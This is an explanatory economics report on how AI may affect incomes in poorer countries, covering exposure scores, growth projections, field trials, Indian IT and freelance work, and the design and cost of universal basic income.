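But quick adoption often means shallow use. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in the United States and six developing countries. Among American firms, 34% used chatbots and 24% used agents or AI that automates a process. The averages in the developing countries were 20% and 10%. The gap was widest among firms with 20 or more workers, where 42% of American firms used agents or automation, compared with 14% of firms in the developing countries.

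### Why the poorest countries might notice little

In Burundi, 3.1% of workers have white-collar jobs. Almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. A market trader can ask a chatbot how to price vegetables, but spends most of the day buying, carrying and selling them.

Exposure scores probably overstate how exposed poor countries are to AI. Mahler and colleagues point out that many workers there have no computer or internet connection, and that some widely used scores assume everyone does the tasks in American job descriptions. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, checked that assumption against surveys of workers' skills. They found that even in occupations that count as highly exposed, workers in developing countries did substantially fewer of the non-routine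 analytical tasks that AI is best at.

AI could reach farm and factory work later. In the World Bank's moderate scenario, 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed to AI by 2035. If AI learns to do manual tasks, the share exceeds 50%.

The income gap can grow even if AI has little effect on the poorest countries. If AI raises incomes in Germany and leaves those in Burundi unchanged, the ratio between them rises. The gap stays the same only if AI does little for rich countries too. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimates that AI will raise American productivity by 0.66% in total over ten years.

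### The arithmetic of a country's gain

Acemoglu's method starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. Roughly, if an activity makes up 4% of an economy's output and its cost falls by a quarter, the economy gains 1%. For AI, this gives:

gain in output = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work where people use it × cost saved on that work

The table applies the formula to Luxembourg and Burundi, which have the highest and lowest exposure scores that Murugan and colleagues found. The adoption rates and the assumed one-quarter cut in task costs from AI are invented.

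| Case | Exposure | Adoption | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 0.37 | 50% | 4.6% |
| Burundi | 0.14 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Burundi with Luxembourg's exposure | 0.37 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Burundi with Luxembourg's adoption | 0.14 | 50% | 1.8% |

Luxembourg gains 26 times as much from AI as Burundi. Most of the difference comes from adoption, which is ten times higher in Luxembourg, while exposure to AI is only 2.6 times higher. A government can help people adopt AI within a few years, but it cannot move a mostly agricultural workforce into office jobs that quickly.

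The World Bank applied the same method to real data from 52 countries. It expects advanced economies to gain more than twice as much as emerging and developing ones. Lower adoption explains about two-thirds of the difference and lower exposure the remaining third.

The formula gives a one-time rise in output, not extra growth every year. A rise of this size alone would barely change the gap. UNDP puts Singapore's income at nearly 200 times Afghanistan's. If Singapore gained 4.6% and Afghanistan 0.2%, the ratio would rise from 200 to about 209. A divergence like the 19th century's would require AI to keep raising growth in rich countries for decades, for example by speeding up research.

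### What an exposure score measures

The formula needs the share of *output* that comes from exposed work, but the national exposure scores from Murugan and colleagues are averages across workers. They took their job scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. ILO researchers started from a Polish list of almost 30,000 tasks, asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the rest. Murugan and colleagues then averaged the scores within 40 groups of occupations and weighted each group by its share of a country's workers.

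If half of a country's workers were farmers with an AI exposure score of 0.1 and the other half clerks with a score of 0.5, the country would score 0.3. But clerks usually earn more than farmers and account for more than half of output. In India, white-collar workers hold 14% of jobs and earn 30% of wages. Averaging scores across workers therefore understates how much of India's output AI could affect.

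Other errors go the opposite way. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69% of Burundi's score, so if AI does nothing for them, Burundi's gain in the table shrinks by more than two-thirds. The formula can also count the same disadvantage twice. If adoption is the share of all people who use AI, it is low in Burundi partly because few people there do office work.

The exposure scores mostly reflect how many people work in offices. The white-collar share of employment explains 91% of the differences among the 141 countries, and average income explains 77%. Luxembourg scores high largely because of its finance industry.

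Countries with higher exposure scores also use AI more. A country whose score is 0.10 higher, roughly the difference between India and the United States, uses Claude about 12 times as much per working-age person, and its adoption rate in Microsoft's data is about 20 percentage points higher. But once Murugan and colleagues accounted for income and white-collar work, the scores barely improved predictions of AI use. The scores therefore cannot show whether Indians use Claude less because fewer of them have suitable jobs or because fewer can afford it.

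### Disruption before benefits

Gmyrek and colleagues cover 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment. They warn that developing countries may feel the disruption from AI before its benefits, partly because internet access is uneven. In a hypothetical example, a bank in a capital city can replace a clerk with AI right away because the clerk already works on a computer with a fast connection, while a village teacher whom AI could help has neither and so misses the benefit.

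The jobs at risk are few but matter a lot for growth. The World Bank reports that finance, information technology and professional services provided 2% of Kenya's jobs but 19% of its growth between 2006 and 2019. If AI slows hiring in such industries, a country can lose much of its growth without a visible rise in unemployment. Workers who lose these jobs also have less protection, since few people in developing countries have social insurance.

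So far, the disruption has come mainly to rich countries. A study of job adverts in 84 economies, cited by the World Bank, found that ChatGPT's release reduced adverts for easily automated work in high-income countries. In the other countries, the effect was much smaller and indistinguishable from zero. Online adverts capture little of the work people find through relatives or at a market, and the average may hide losses in outsourced office work.

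### What economic models project

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses a model of the world economy in which industries and countries trade and adjust to AI. Countries in the model differ in their exposure to AI, their preparedness for it and their access to it. The model suggests that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access narrow this difference but are unlikely to close it.

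*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements study by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing 16 industries across 56 economies. AI seems to help most in industries that depend on knowledge and skilled labour, especially in countries that are well prepared for it. Advanced economies have more of those industries, so they are likely to gain more in the short run. This type of comparison is better for identifying who gains more than for measuring how much anyone gains.

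In the World Bank's projections for the 2020s, AI slows the catching-up of poorer economies but does not reverse it.

| Yearly growth the economy can sustain | Without AI | With AI, most optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Difference | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |

Without AI, the emerging and developing economies would double in size relative to the advanced ones in about 25 years. In the optimistic scenario for AI, this would take about 55 years, though both groups would grow faster than before. These figures compare the size of whole economies. Income per person would catch up more slowly because population is growing faster in poorer countries.

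In the least optimistic scenario, AI raises growth in rich countries by only 0.1 percentage points. Whether AI widens the income gap between countries therefore depends more on how much it raises growth in rich countries than on what happens in poor ones.

All of these projections depend on assumptions about adoption. In the World Bank's baseline, the gap in AI use between high-income and other countries grows from 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035. The gap would shrink only if use grew much faster in poorer countries than in rich ones, which the Bank considers unlikely. Despite its warning, UNDP estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to yearly growth once people use it widely.

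### What field trials in poorer countries have found

Trials can test whether AI supplies scarce expertise. The World Bank describes a randomised trial in Ghana of Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use by text message. Rori combines scripted lessons with a large AI model and costs about $5 per pupil to run. In the trial, it raised scores by roughly as much as a year of learning.

PROMPTS, a text service in Kenya, answers questions in Swahili from pregnant women and new mothers. In a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to it learned more and sought care more often than women without it. More than 3 million people have since enrolled.

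In a trial in the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their crops. Others changed their plans and saved as much as $560 each. Because the forecasts don't write text or code, the trial is evidence about AI in general, not chatbots. It also suggests that AI can help farmers more than their exposure scores imply, since those scores measure the tasks AI could take over, and a better forecast takes over none.

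The least encouraging result comes from an AI business mentor for small-business owners in Kenya. It improved results for businesses that were already doing well and worsened them for weaker ones. Owners of the stronger businesses asked for advice specific to their business and used it, while owners of the weaker ones tended to follow generic advice even when it did not suit them.

In the call-centre study, by contrast, the least experienced workers gained most. This may be because a call-centre worker gets one customer's question at a time, and the company has already decided what a good answer looks like. A shopkeeper has to work out what to ask and then judge the reply, much as a developer does with an agent's code. If the same holds between countries, AI would help most where managers are already good, and the income gap would grow.

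People can learn to use AI tools better, though. In a 2026 study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, telling founders how other firms had used AI successfully raised their start-ups' AI use by 44% and almost doubled the start-ups' revenue.

AI tools can also fail when people use them far from where they were built. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the clinic's lighting differed from that in its training images.

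Even a successful trial does not show that a country will become richer. A ten-year-old who learns more mathematics this year will not raise national output until the 2030s or 2040s, and only if better jobs exist by then. The health service may save lives without any visible effect on income per person.

### Money that migrants send home

AI can also change a country's income through people who work abroad. In 2024, migrants sent Tajikistan money equal to 48% of its economic output, mostly from Russia. Money from migrants equals about 25% of output in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of it comes from the United States.

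Murugan and colleagues adjusted their scores to account for the countries from which migrants send money home. Tajikistan's own score is 0.22, lower than that of about four-fifths of countries. The adjustment raises it to 0.30, about the same as Russia's. It also raises the scores of 18 of the 19 countries where such payments exceed 10% of output.

The adjusted scores may overstate the danger, because they treat migrants as if they had the average job in the host country. AI that replaces Russian accountants does not directly threaten the wage of a Tajik migrant who lays bricks in Moscow. It might still lower that wage indirectly, if accountants who lose their jobs stop buying new flats. AI could also raise the migrant's pay by making Russia richer.

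### Which findings separate the three views

Poor countries' greater reliance on farming and informal trade, where AI may have little to offer, cannot explain most of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. In April 2025, an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although exposure to AI was only 3 times higher. Something else, such as prices, skills or language, must also be limiting use. If exposure scores are too high for poor countries, that might explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

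The firm survey supports this conclusion. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported using AI about as much as American firms, even though Kenya's exposure score is 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the United States. But formal firms with five or more workers are unusual in those two countries, and none of the seven countries surveyed is low-income.

It is harder to tell whether poorer countries will fall further behind or catch up. According to Microsoft's figures, AI use has risen at about the same rate in richer and poorer countries since early 2025, which supports neither outcome. The trials show that AI can supply expertise cheaply, but also that weaker businesses can lose from it. The models mostly predict that the income gap will widen, but they assume that poorer countries will keep using AI less than richer ones.

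Nobody has yet measured what AI has done to the national income of a poor country. The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of faster growth from AI is hard to find anywhere. Only 0.2% of articles on the use of AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

The countries with the most at stake have the poorest statistics. Website traffic to ChatGPT greatly undercounts AI use in China. Murugan and colleagues have no exposure scores for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia, because the ILO lacks detailed enough job data for them. Saudi Arabia employs millions of migrants, so without its score they cannot properly estimate how AI there might affect the families who live on the money those migrants send home.

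## What coding AI does to countries that sell software work abroad

AI in rich countries can affect incomes in poorer ones through migrants' wages. It can affect them more directly through software exports, because a foreign client can give the same work to an AI agent.

India sells more software work abroad than any other developing country. In February, its industry association estimated that the technology industry would earn $315 billion in the year to March 2026, including $246 billion from exports (Nasscom, *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling*, 2026). Those exports equal about 6% of India's economic output, which *India Tech’s Next Innings* (Gupta, Gandhi and Bahal, 2026) puts at $4.2 trillion. The industry employs 5.95 million people (Dataquest, *India’s tech industry to grow 6.1% to $315 bn in FY26*). If export work needs as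 many people per dollar as the industry's other work, it supports about 4.6 million jobs.

The Philippines, Pakistan and Bangladesh sell less software work abroad. The Philippines mainly exports call-centre and office services, where AI has a similar effect. Staff in the call-centre study solved 15% more problems per hour, and at that rate the same number of calls would take 13% fewer hours. Many Pakistani and Bangladeshi programmers and designers find foreign clients through freelance websites.

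Developers in all these countries compete with AI for foreign clients' work and pay for AI out of lower incomes. An engineer who earns $20 an hour has to work five hours to pay for Anthropic's $100 plan, compared with 75 minutes for one who earns $80 an hour.

### A ten-hour task

Suppose an American company needs programming work that takes an engineer ten hours. An engineer in the United States costs $80 an hour. One in India costs $20 an hour, plus $100 for coordination, which covers writing detailed instructions, holding calls across time zones and sorting out misunderstandings. With AI, the tokens cost $40 and an engineer spends two hours reviewing the result. These prices are invented.

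| Who does the task | Engineer's time | Coordination | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American engineer | $800 | $0 | $0 | $800 |
| Indian engineer | $200 | $100 | $0 | $300 |
| AI, with American review | $160 | $0 | $40 | $200 |
| AI, with Indian review | $40 | $100 | $40 | $180 |

Sending the task to India saves the company $500 without AI but only $20 with it. The work may stay in India, but the paid hours fall from ten to two and the engineer's pay falls from $200 to $40. The AI provider also earns $40 from the task.

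A small change in costs would eliminate the $20 advantage. The next table shows how much each cost would have to change, with the others unchanged, for American and Indian review to cost the same.

| Cost | In the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | $100 | $120 |
| Indian engineer's hourly rate | $20 | $30 |
| American engineer's hourly rate | $80 | $70 |
| Hours of review | 2 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

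The cost of coordination matters most. Without it, AI with Indian review would cost $80 and easily be the cheapest option. Better AI could hurt India here, because if agents make fewer mistakes, each task needs less review. The company then saves less from India's lower wages but may still pay the same for coordination.

Long contracts help India because they spread the cost of coordination over many tasks. If a company sends ten related tasks to one Indian team and pays $400 to coordinate them all, each task costs $40 to coordinate and $80 to review, for a total of $120, compared with $200 for American review. One-off jobs are more likely to go back to the United States.

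The token bill doesn't affect the choice between American and Indian review, because both include it. But if tokens cost more than $160, the Indian engineer working without AI is cheapest, at $300. Some companies do spend heavily. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Nvidia vice president said his team's compute costs far more than its staff, though his team works on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute.

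Clients and Indian companies are trying to keep token bills down. Three of India's five largest IT services firms report that clients now give routine work to smaller models and save the larger ones for complex tasks (HFS Research's *AI meter is running, India’s IT clients are rethinking their models* (2026)). According to KrASIA, some Indian start-ups use Chinese open-weight models, which an investor says cut costs by an order of magnitude. Business Today's *Accenture’s $29 Claude cap raises a question for Indian IT* (2026) describes a dispute over who pays for the tokens.

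Cheaper software could bring India more work, but India would need five times as many tasks to keep the same number of paid hours. If the price of a task falls from $300 to $180, that would require an elasticity of demand of about 3.2. The most generous estimate from the American figures was 2.4. India could also win tasks that American engineers used to do themselves for $800, but each would bring only two hours of work.

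### Whether multinationals have moved work to or from India

AI could make Indian engineers, for example, more attractive to foreign employers by making coordination easier. It could help them communicate across languages and understand a company's code without asking colleagues at headquarters. But if a company can describe work well enough to send it abroad, it can often describe that work to an AI agent too. Companies may also find it easier to cut hiring abroad, where they face less social pressure and risk less damage to their reputation.

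To test which effect is stronger, Raymond and Dillon compared early and late contract reviews among the 4,509 firms in their sample with staff in India. A year after the review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India (0.060 log points) and about 3% lower in the firm's home country (0.029 log points). The Indian estimate has a standard error of 0.189 log points, so it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether hiring fell more in India or at home.

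This is weak evidence against the hope that AI would move hiring to India, and it is not enough to establish that India lost more than the home country. The sample also covers only firms based in the Americas and Europe, so it leaves out hiring by Indian IT services companies, which would lose work if clients replaced them with AI.

### Staff and revenue at Indian IT firms

India's five largest IT services firms are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Together they added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The comparison makes 2026 look better than it was, because TCS decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people in 2025. Wipro's headcount fell sharply in the latest quarter.

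The increase is also small compared with earlier losses. The top firms employ 5% to 6% fewer people than in 2023, according to Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), a Chinese translation of reports in the Financial Times and an Indian newspaper. For a workforce of about a million, that is a loss of more than 50,000 jobs, so the firms have regained less than a third of them.

Indian IT firms traditionally grew by hiring more people and billing clients for their time. Aditya Jhaver of the credit rating company Crisil argues that AI is breaking this link because clients now ask for the same results from fewer people. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that he does not expect mass recruitment to return, even if revenue growth recovers to more than 10% a year. Revenue growth has been in low single digits since the year to March 2024, partly because of weak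 demand worldwide.

The figures only partly support this argument. Nasscom estimated that revenue across the whole technology industry grew 6.1% in the year to March 2026, while employment grew 2.3%. According to Business Standard, its president accepts that revenue and employment are diverging and that firms recruit less on campuses. But the gap was almost the same the year before, when revenue grew 5.9% and employment 2.3%. Rising prices could also explain part of the gap.

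At the five largest firms, staff numbers and revenue still seem to move together. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research company UnearthInsight, expects staff to grow by 3% to 4% this year and revenue across the industry by 2% to 4%. If AI had already let these firms deliver much more with the same people, revenue should be growing faster than staff, unless clients are demanding prices low enough to offset the extra output.

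Experience seems to protect Indian IT workers less than it protects American developers. Neeti Sharma, who heads the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms were replacing fewer people than they laid off, particularly among staff with 5 to 12 years of experience. These workers maintain applications, test software by hand or run support desks. The tasks in these jobs are fairly easy to separate, so years of practice don't make a worker hard to replace. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles is growing by about 16% a year, but Sharma warns that people who lose traditional jobs may lack the skills for these roles.

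### Foreign companies' own centres

A fall in jobs at Indian IT firms can overstate the loss to Indian developers, because other employers are hiring them. Many foreign companies have opened their own offices in India (global capability centres) instead of paying an Indian contractor. Nasscom describes these centres as a source of growth and reports that they are taking on more responsibility for products and decisions. Among the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied, 58% already employed at least one technical worker in India in 2021 and 2022.

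IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reports that the job site foundit's index of hiring for IT occupations rose 10% in a year, while its index for the IT industry fell 6%. Banks, manufacturers, health care companies and foreign companies' centres were creating technology jobs that IT firms used to provide. The figures do not separate the foreign companies' centres from the other employers, so they cannot show how many jobs each group added.

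Such centres may also keep their work for longer. Their staff work on the same systems for years, so the company has less to explain with each task. If this cut coordination costs in the example from $100 to $50, Indian review would be $70 cheaper than American review instead of $20. But India gains less from a centre's profit, which goes to its foreign parent, than from an Indian contractor's, which belongs to the contractor's shareholders, many of them Indian.

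India's large IT firms hope to install and run AI systems for American companies. *Indian IT industry wants to take on 'unglamorous' AI work* (Punit, 2026) describes this work as their next source of profit. Rohit Tandon, who leads AI consulting at Deloitte in the United States, doubts that these firms can lead India's move to AI in their present form, because they have competed mainly on low cost. He predicts that new companies are more likely to lead it (*India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model*, Business Standard, 2026). That might be good for India's economy without helping the people the old firms no longer hire.

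### Are entry-level jobs vanishing or changing?

According to foundit, one in four entry-level IT jobs disappeared in the year to August 2026. The IT industry's share of all graduate hiring fell from 32% to 24%. Since graduate hiring as a whole fell by 10%, IT companies seem to have hired about a third fewer graduates than a year earlier. Hiring of people with 7 to 10 years of experience rose by 11%, the only increase for any experience group. This seems to conflict with Sharma's account, though companies could be laying off experienced testers while hiring experienced cloud engineers.

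IT firms answer that entry-level jobs are changing rather than vanishing. Rajesh Varrier, the chairman of Cognizant India, makes this case in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026). A survey by Cognizant (2026) and the education company Pearson found that AI already does 37% of entry-level tasks in India, a result Varrier calls "a fundamental redesign of roles". Cognizant is American but has most of its staff in India. Free Press Journal's *Cognizant Plans To Hire 25,000 Freshers In 2026* reports its finance chief as saying that AI makes junior engineers more productive.

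Cognizant's hiring plans support its argument better than the survey does. The company plans to hire 20% more graduates than in 2025. *Cognizant CEO is swimming against the tide on AI* (Fore, 2026) reports that its chief executive believes AI will not eliminate entry-level jobs. Cognizant's rivals are still recruiting too.

| Company | Planned graduate hires | Progress or comparison |
|---|---|---|
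| TCS | 25,000 | |
| Cognizant | 24,000 to 25,000 | 20% more than in 2025 |
| Infosys | 20,000 | 8,000 hired by September |
| Wipro | 7,500 | 1,000 hired this year, same target as last year's total |

Cognizant's plan covers the calendar year 2026, and the others cover the year to March 2027. The four companies' plans total about 77,000 jobs. Each year, 8 to 10 million young Indians enter the labour market, so that is fewer than one job for every hundred of them.

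The new entry-level jobs are also few. AI roles, mostly operating and checking AI systems, rose from about 1% to 4% of entry-level hiring in foundit's data, while the IT industry's share fell by 8 percentage points. Graduates can find work elsewhere, and medical and sales roles both took a larger share of graduate hiring. But software was unusual in offering middle-class pay to large numbers of graduates. CNA's *India's IT industry grapples with developing future talent* (2026) also raises the risk that firms will later run short of experienced workers, the same training problem American firms face.

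### Freelancers who use AI and lose work to it

Freelancers on online platforms have no employer to absorb token costs or a fall in prices. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in design, software, marketing and writing between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI, and 16, including 13 of the users, believed it was replacing freelance work.

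The freelancers Hasan interviewed did gain from AI. A student who builds websites no longer wrote 40% of her code herself, and a designer estimated that a logo took 15 minutes instead of three to five days. But freelancers on a fixed fee keep such gains only until customers learn of them, and the interviews suggest that some customers have. One freelancer described a client who didn't have to use AI to get a lower price. When she asked why the offer was lower, the client answered that AI could do the job.

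Another freelancer described an informal rule in his community against designing a logo for less than $5. Designers now charge $1 to $3. Paying for a $20 monthly AI plan takes ten logos at $2 each, up from four at $5. He blamed cheap template websites and new freelancers who undercut the others, as well as AI.

Hasan describes an "adoption bind", in which each freelancer has to use AI to keep up, but the price of the work falls when competitors and clients use it too. He presents this as an idea to test, since only three of his 30 participants described price pressure directly and none thought that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. He recruited the participants through personal networks and Facebook groups, and 25 of them were students.

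Hasan cites a study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, which found that job posts on a leading freelance platform for writing and coding that AI could easily automate fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for more manual work. The models available then were much weaker than today's. Since then, coding agents could have reduced demand further, or cheaper software could have brought in new clients.

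A web developer told Hasan that some clients now build 60% to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. This fits the view that experienced developers gain. However, *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on freelancers' skills, cites research in which top-rated freelancers lost contracts and earnings just as others did, and may even have been hit hardest. A likely reason is that freelance platforms sell work one task at a time. Knowing a company well protects a senior employee's job, but a freelancer hired for a single task has little chance to gain that knowledge.

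## Universal basic income and how it would be paid for

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a work requirement or a means test. Employees who lose their jobs can usually claim unemployment benefit for a while. UBI would also reach people who usually cannot claim it, such as graduates who cannot find a first job and freelancers whose clients switch to AI agents.

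Supporters also like UBI as a response to AI because no official has to decide whether AI caused a particular person's job loss. Some add that it would support consumer spending. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for an advocacy network, reports the futurist Martin Ford's view that if jobs stop putting money in consumers' hands, the economy will need something else that does. Demand would not simply disappear, because the owners of AI would still spend or invest their profits. But rich people save more of each extra dollar, and Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, see a greater risk that spending will lag behind what the economy can produce.

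### UBI and similar payments

A negative income tax pays only people with low incomes, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. Suppose the payment is $12,000 a year for someone with no earnings and shrinks by 20 cents for each dollar earned. The table compares this with a $12,000 UBI combined with an extra 20% tax on all earnings.

| Yearly earnings | UBI | Extra 20% tax | Net effect of UBI and tax | Negative income tax |
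|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 | +$8,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $130,000 | $12,000 | $26,000 | −$14,000 | $0 |

Up to $60,000, the two schemes leave people with the same money. Above that, the UBI scheme collects tax to cover its own cost, while the negative income tax still needs a separate source of funding. A UBI also arrives every month regardless of earnings, whereas a negative income tax depends on the tax office knowing a person's current earnings, which are hard to track for freelancers with irregular income.

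A one-off grant suits someone who wants to start a business, but it gives no further help once the money runs out. A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets on behalf of citizens and can pay them a dividend, which rises and falls with profits. Other proposals would give people access to AI instead of cash, either as a share of computing power ("universal basic compute") or as a monthly allowance of tokens.

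### Who proposes what

Heads of AI companies support different versions of UBI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a UBI. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wants "Universal HIGH INCOME" through government cheques. Sam Altman of OpenAI used to be excited about UBI but now prefers "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed payments alone would not be enough.

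OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, follows Altman's preference in proposing a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, with AI companies providing part of the starting money (Fortune (2026)). According to The Decoder, the paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. Futurism criticises OpenAI for proposing a fund instead of expanding programmes that governments have already tested, such as unemployment insurance.

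Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the American unemployment rate, which was 4.3% in early June. At about 5%, it wants the government to give people investment accounts, which AI companies' shares could help to fund. At about 10%, it wants longer unemployment benefits. It discusses UBI, wealth funds and taxes on AI use only for a third scenario, in which unemployment exceeds any historical peak, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. The accounts come first because they need time to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 invested at birth grows to about $2,400 by age 18, so the accounts would do almost nothing for a developer who loses a job next year.

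Economists who favour UBI mostly combine it with a particular tax. According to Dynan and colleagues, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose a UBI financed by consumption taxes. Ioana Marinescu would pay for one with a tax on the digital economy and add separate help for people who lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues discuss UBI only for the most extreme of their four scenarios, in which AI permanently removes many jobs and all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

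In American politics, public ownership of AI companies has attracted more support than UBI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, campaigned for an "AI dividend" paid from the companies' profits, saying "we want our royalty checks" (Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). President Trump also wants Americans to own part of the AI companies, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this exists.

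In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that basic income deserves serious consideration because of AI. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has gone further, suggesting that it could cushion the disruption, according to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (2026).

### What happens when people receive cash

| Place | Who received money | Payment | Duration | Effect on work |
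|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | About 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Kenya | Every adult in 44 villages | About $23 a month | 12 years | No fall in total work after about two years |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | About 6 more days of work in the second year |
| Alaska | Almost every resident | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | Since 1982 | No change in employment, more part-time work |

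OpenResearch, a research organisation that Altman helped to fund, ran the American trial from late 2020 to late 2023. It chose recipients at random and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In a 2024 working paper, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be in the labour force and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. Recipients and their partners cut their working hours by similar amounts.

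Recipients were still much better off, since they received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group. They spent about $310 a month more, with the largest increases on food, rent and transport. They used much of the time they gained for leisure. The researchers found no clear sign that recipients used the money to hold out for better jobs, which weakens the hope that a UBI alone would move people into more skilled work.

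In a trial run by the charity GiveDirectly in Kenya, 44 villages receive monthly payments for 12 years, 80 received the same monthly amount for two years, 71 received about $500 per adult at once, and 100 received nothing. After about two years, people in the villages that received money worked as much in total as those in the villages that didn't, though some had moved from wage labour into their own small businesses. The two-year payments did less to help people start businesses than the lump sum or the promise of 12 years of income. People may invest more when they receive a large sum at once or can count on income for many years.

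In its basic income experiment, Finland replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 people with an unconditional payment of about the same amount, which they kept if they found work. It therefore tested the effect of removing conditions more than the effect of extra money. Recipients reported better well-being. Their employment also rose slightly, but this is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people during the second year.

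Alaska pays residents a dividend from a public fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before payments began. Employment did not fall, and the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some Alaskans worked less while spending from the dividend created jobs for others.

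### Why no trial tests an economy that has lost its jobs

These experiments took place where people could still find work, so they mainly tested whether cash makes people work less. If AI removes the jobs, that question matters much less. Dynan and colleagues also argue that when there are too few jobs, a government may not mind if some people stop looking for one.

The important questions then are whether people can live on the money for decades and how it affects prices and wages. The American and Finnish trials were too small to affect prices or wages. People also behave differently when they know the money will stop after two or three years, since few would give up a career for it. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but it is too small to live on. Foreign donors funded the payments in Kenya, so the villagers did not pay the taxes that a national UBI would need.

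An experiment in a refugee camp comes closer in one respect, because refugees have few ways to earn a living. Dynan and colleagues report that paid work there improved people's mental well-being more than cash alone, and that two-thirds of those with jobs would have given up their pay temporarily to keep working. They also cite a survey in which 12,000 Americans imagined that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Thirty-nine percent chose a public job for anyone who wanted one as the best response, and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult.

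### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, which is 62% of the roughly $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in fiscal year 2025. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a larger version, $15,000 a year for every person including children, would cost more than $5 trillion. That nearly equals all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

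The gross cost of a universal basic income is more than the amount it would redistribute. In the earlier table, the person earning $60,000 receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 back. People who earn less receive more than they pay, and people who earn more cover the difference. But the tax rate has to be high enough to cover the gross cost, and a higher rate reduces what people keep from extra work, even if their tax equals their payment.

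Replacing existing benefits would save money but hurt many current recipients. Dynan and colleagues note that $15,000 a year is less than two-thirds of the average Social Security pension. They also cite Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, who found that a UBI would send a much larger share of public money to childless, healthy, working-age adults than current programmes do.

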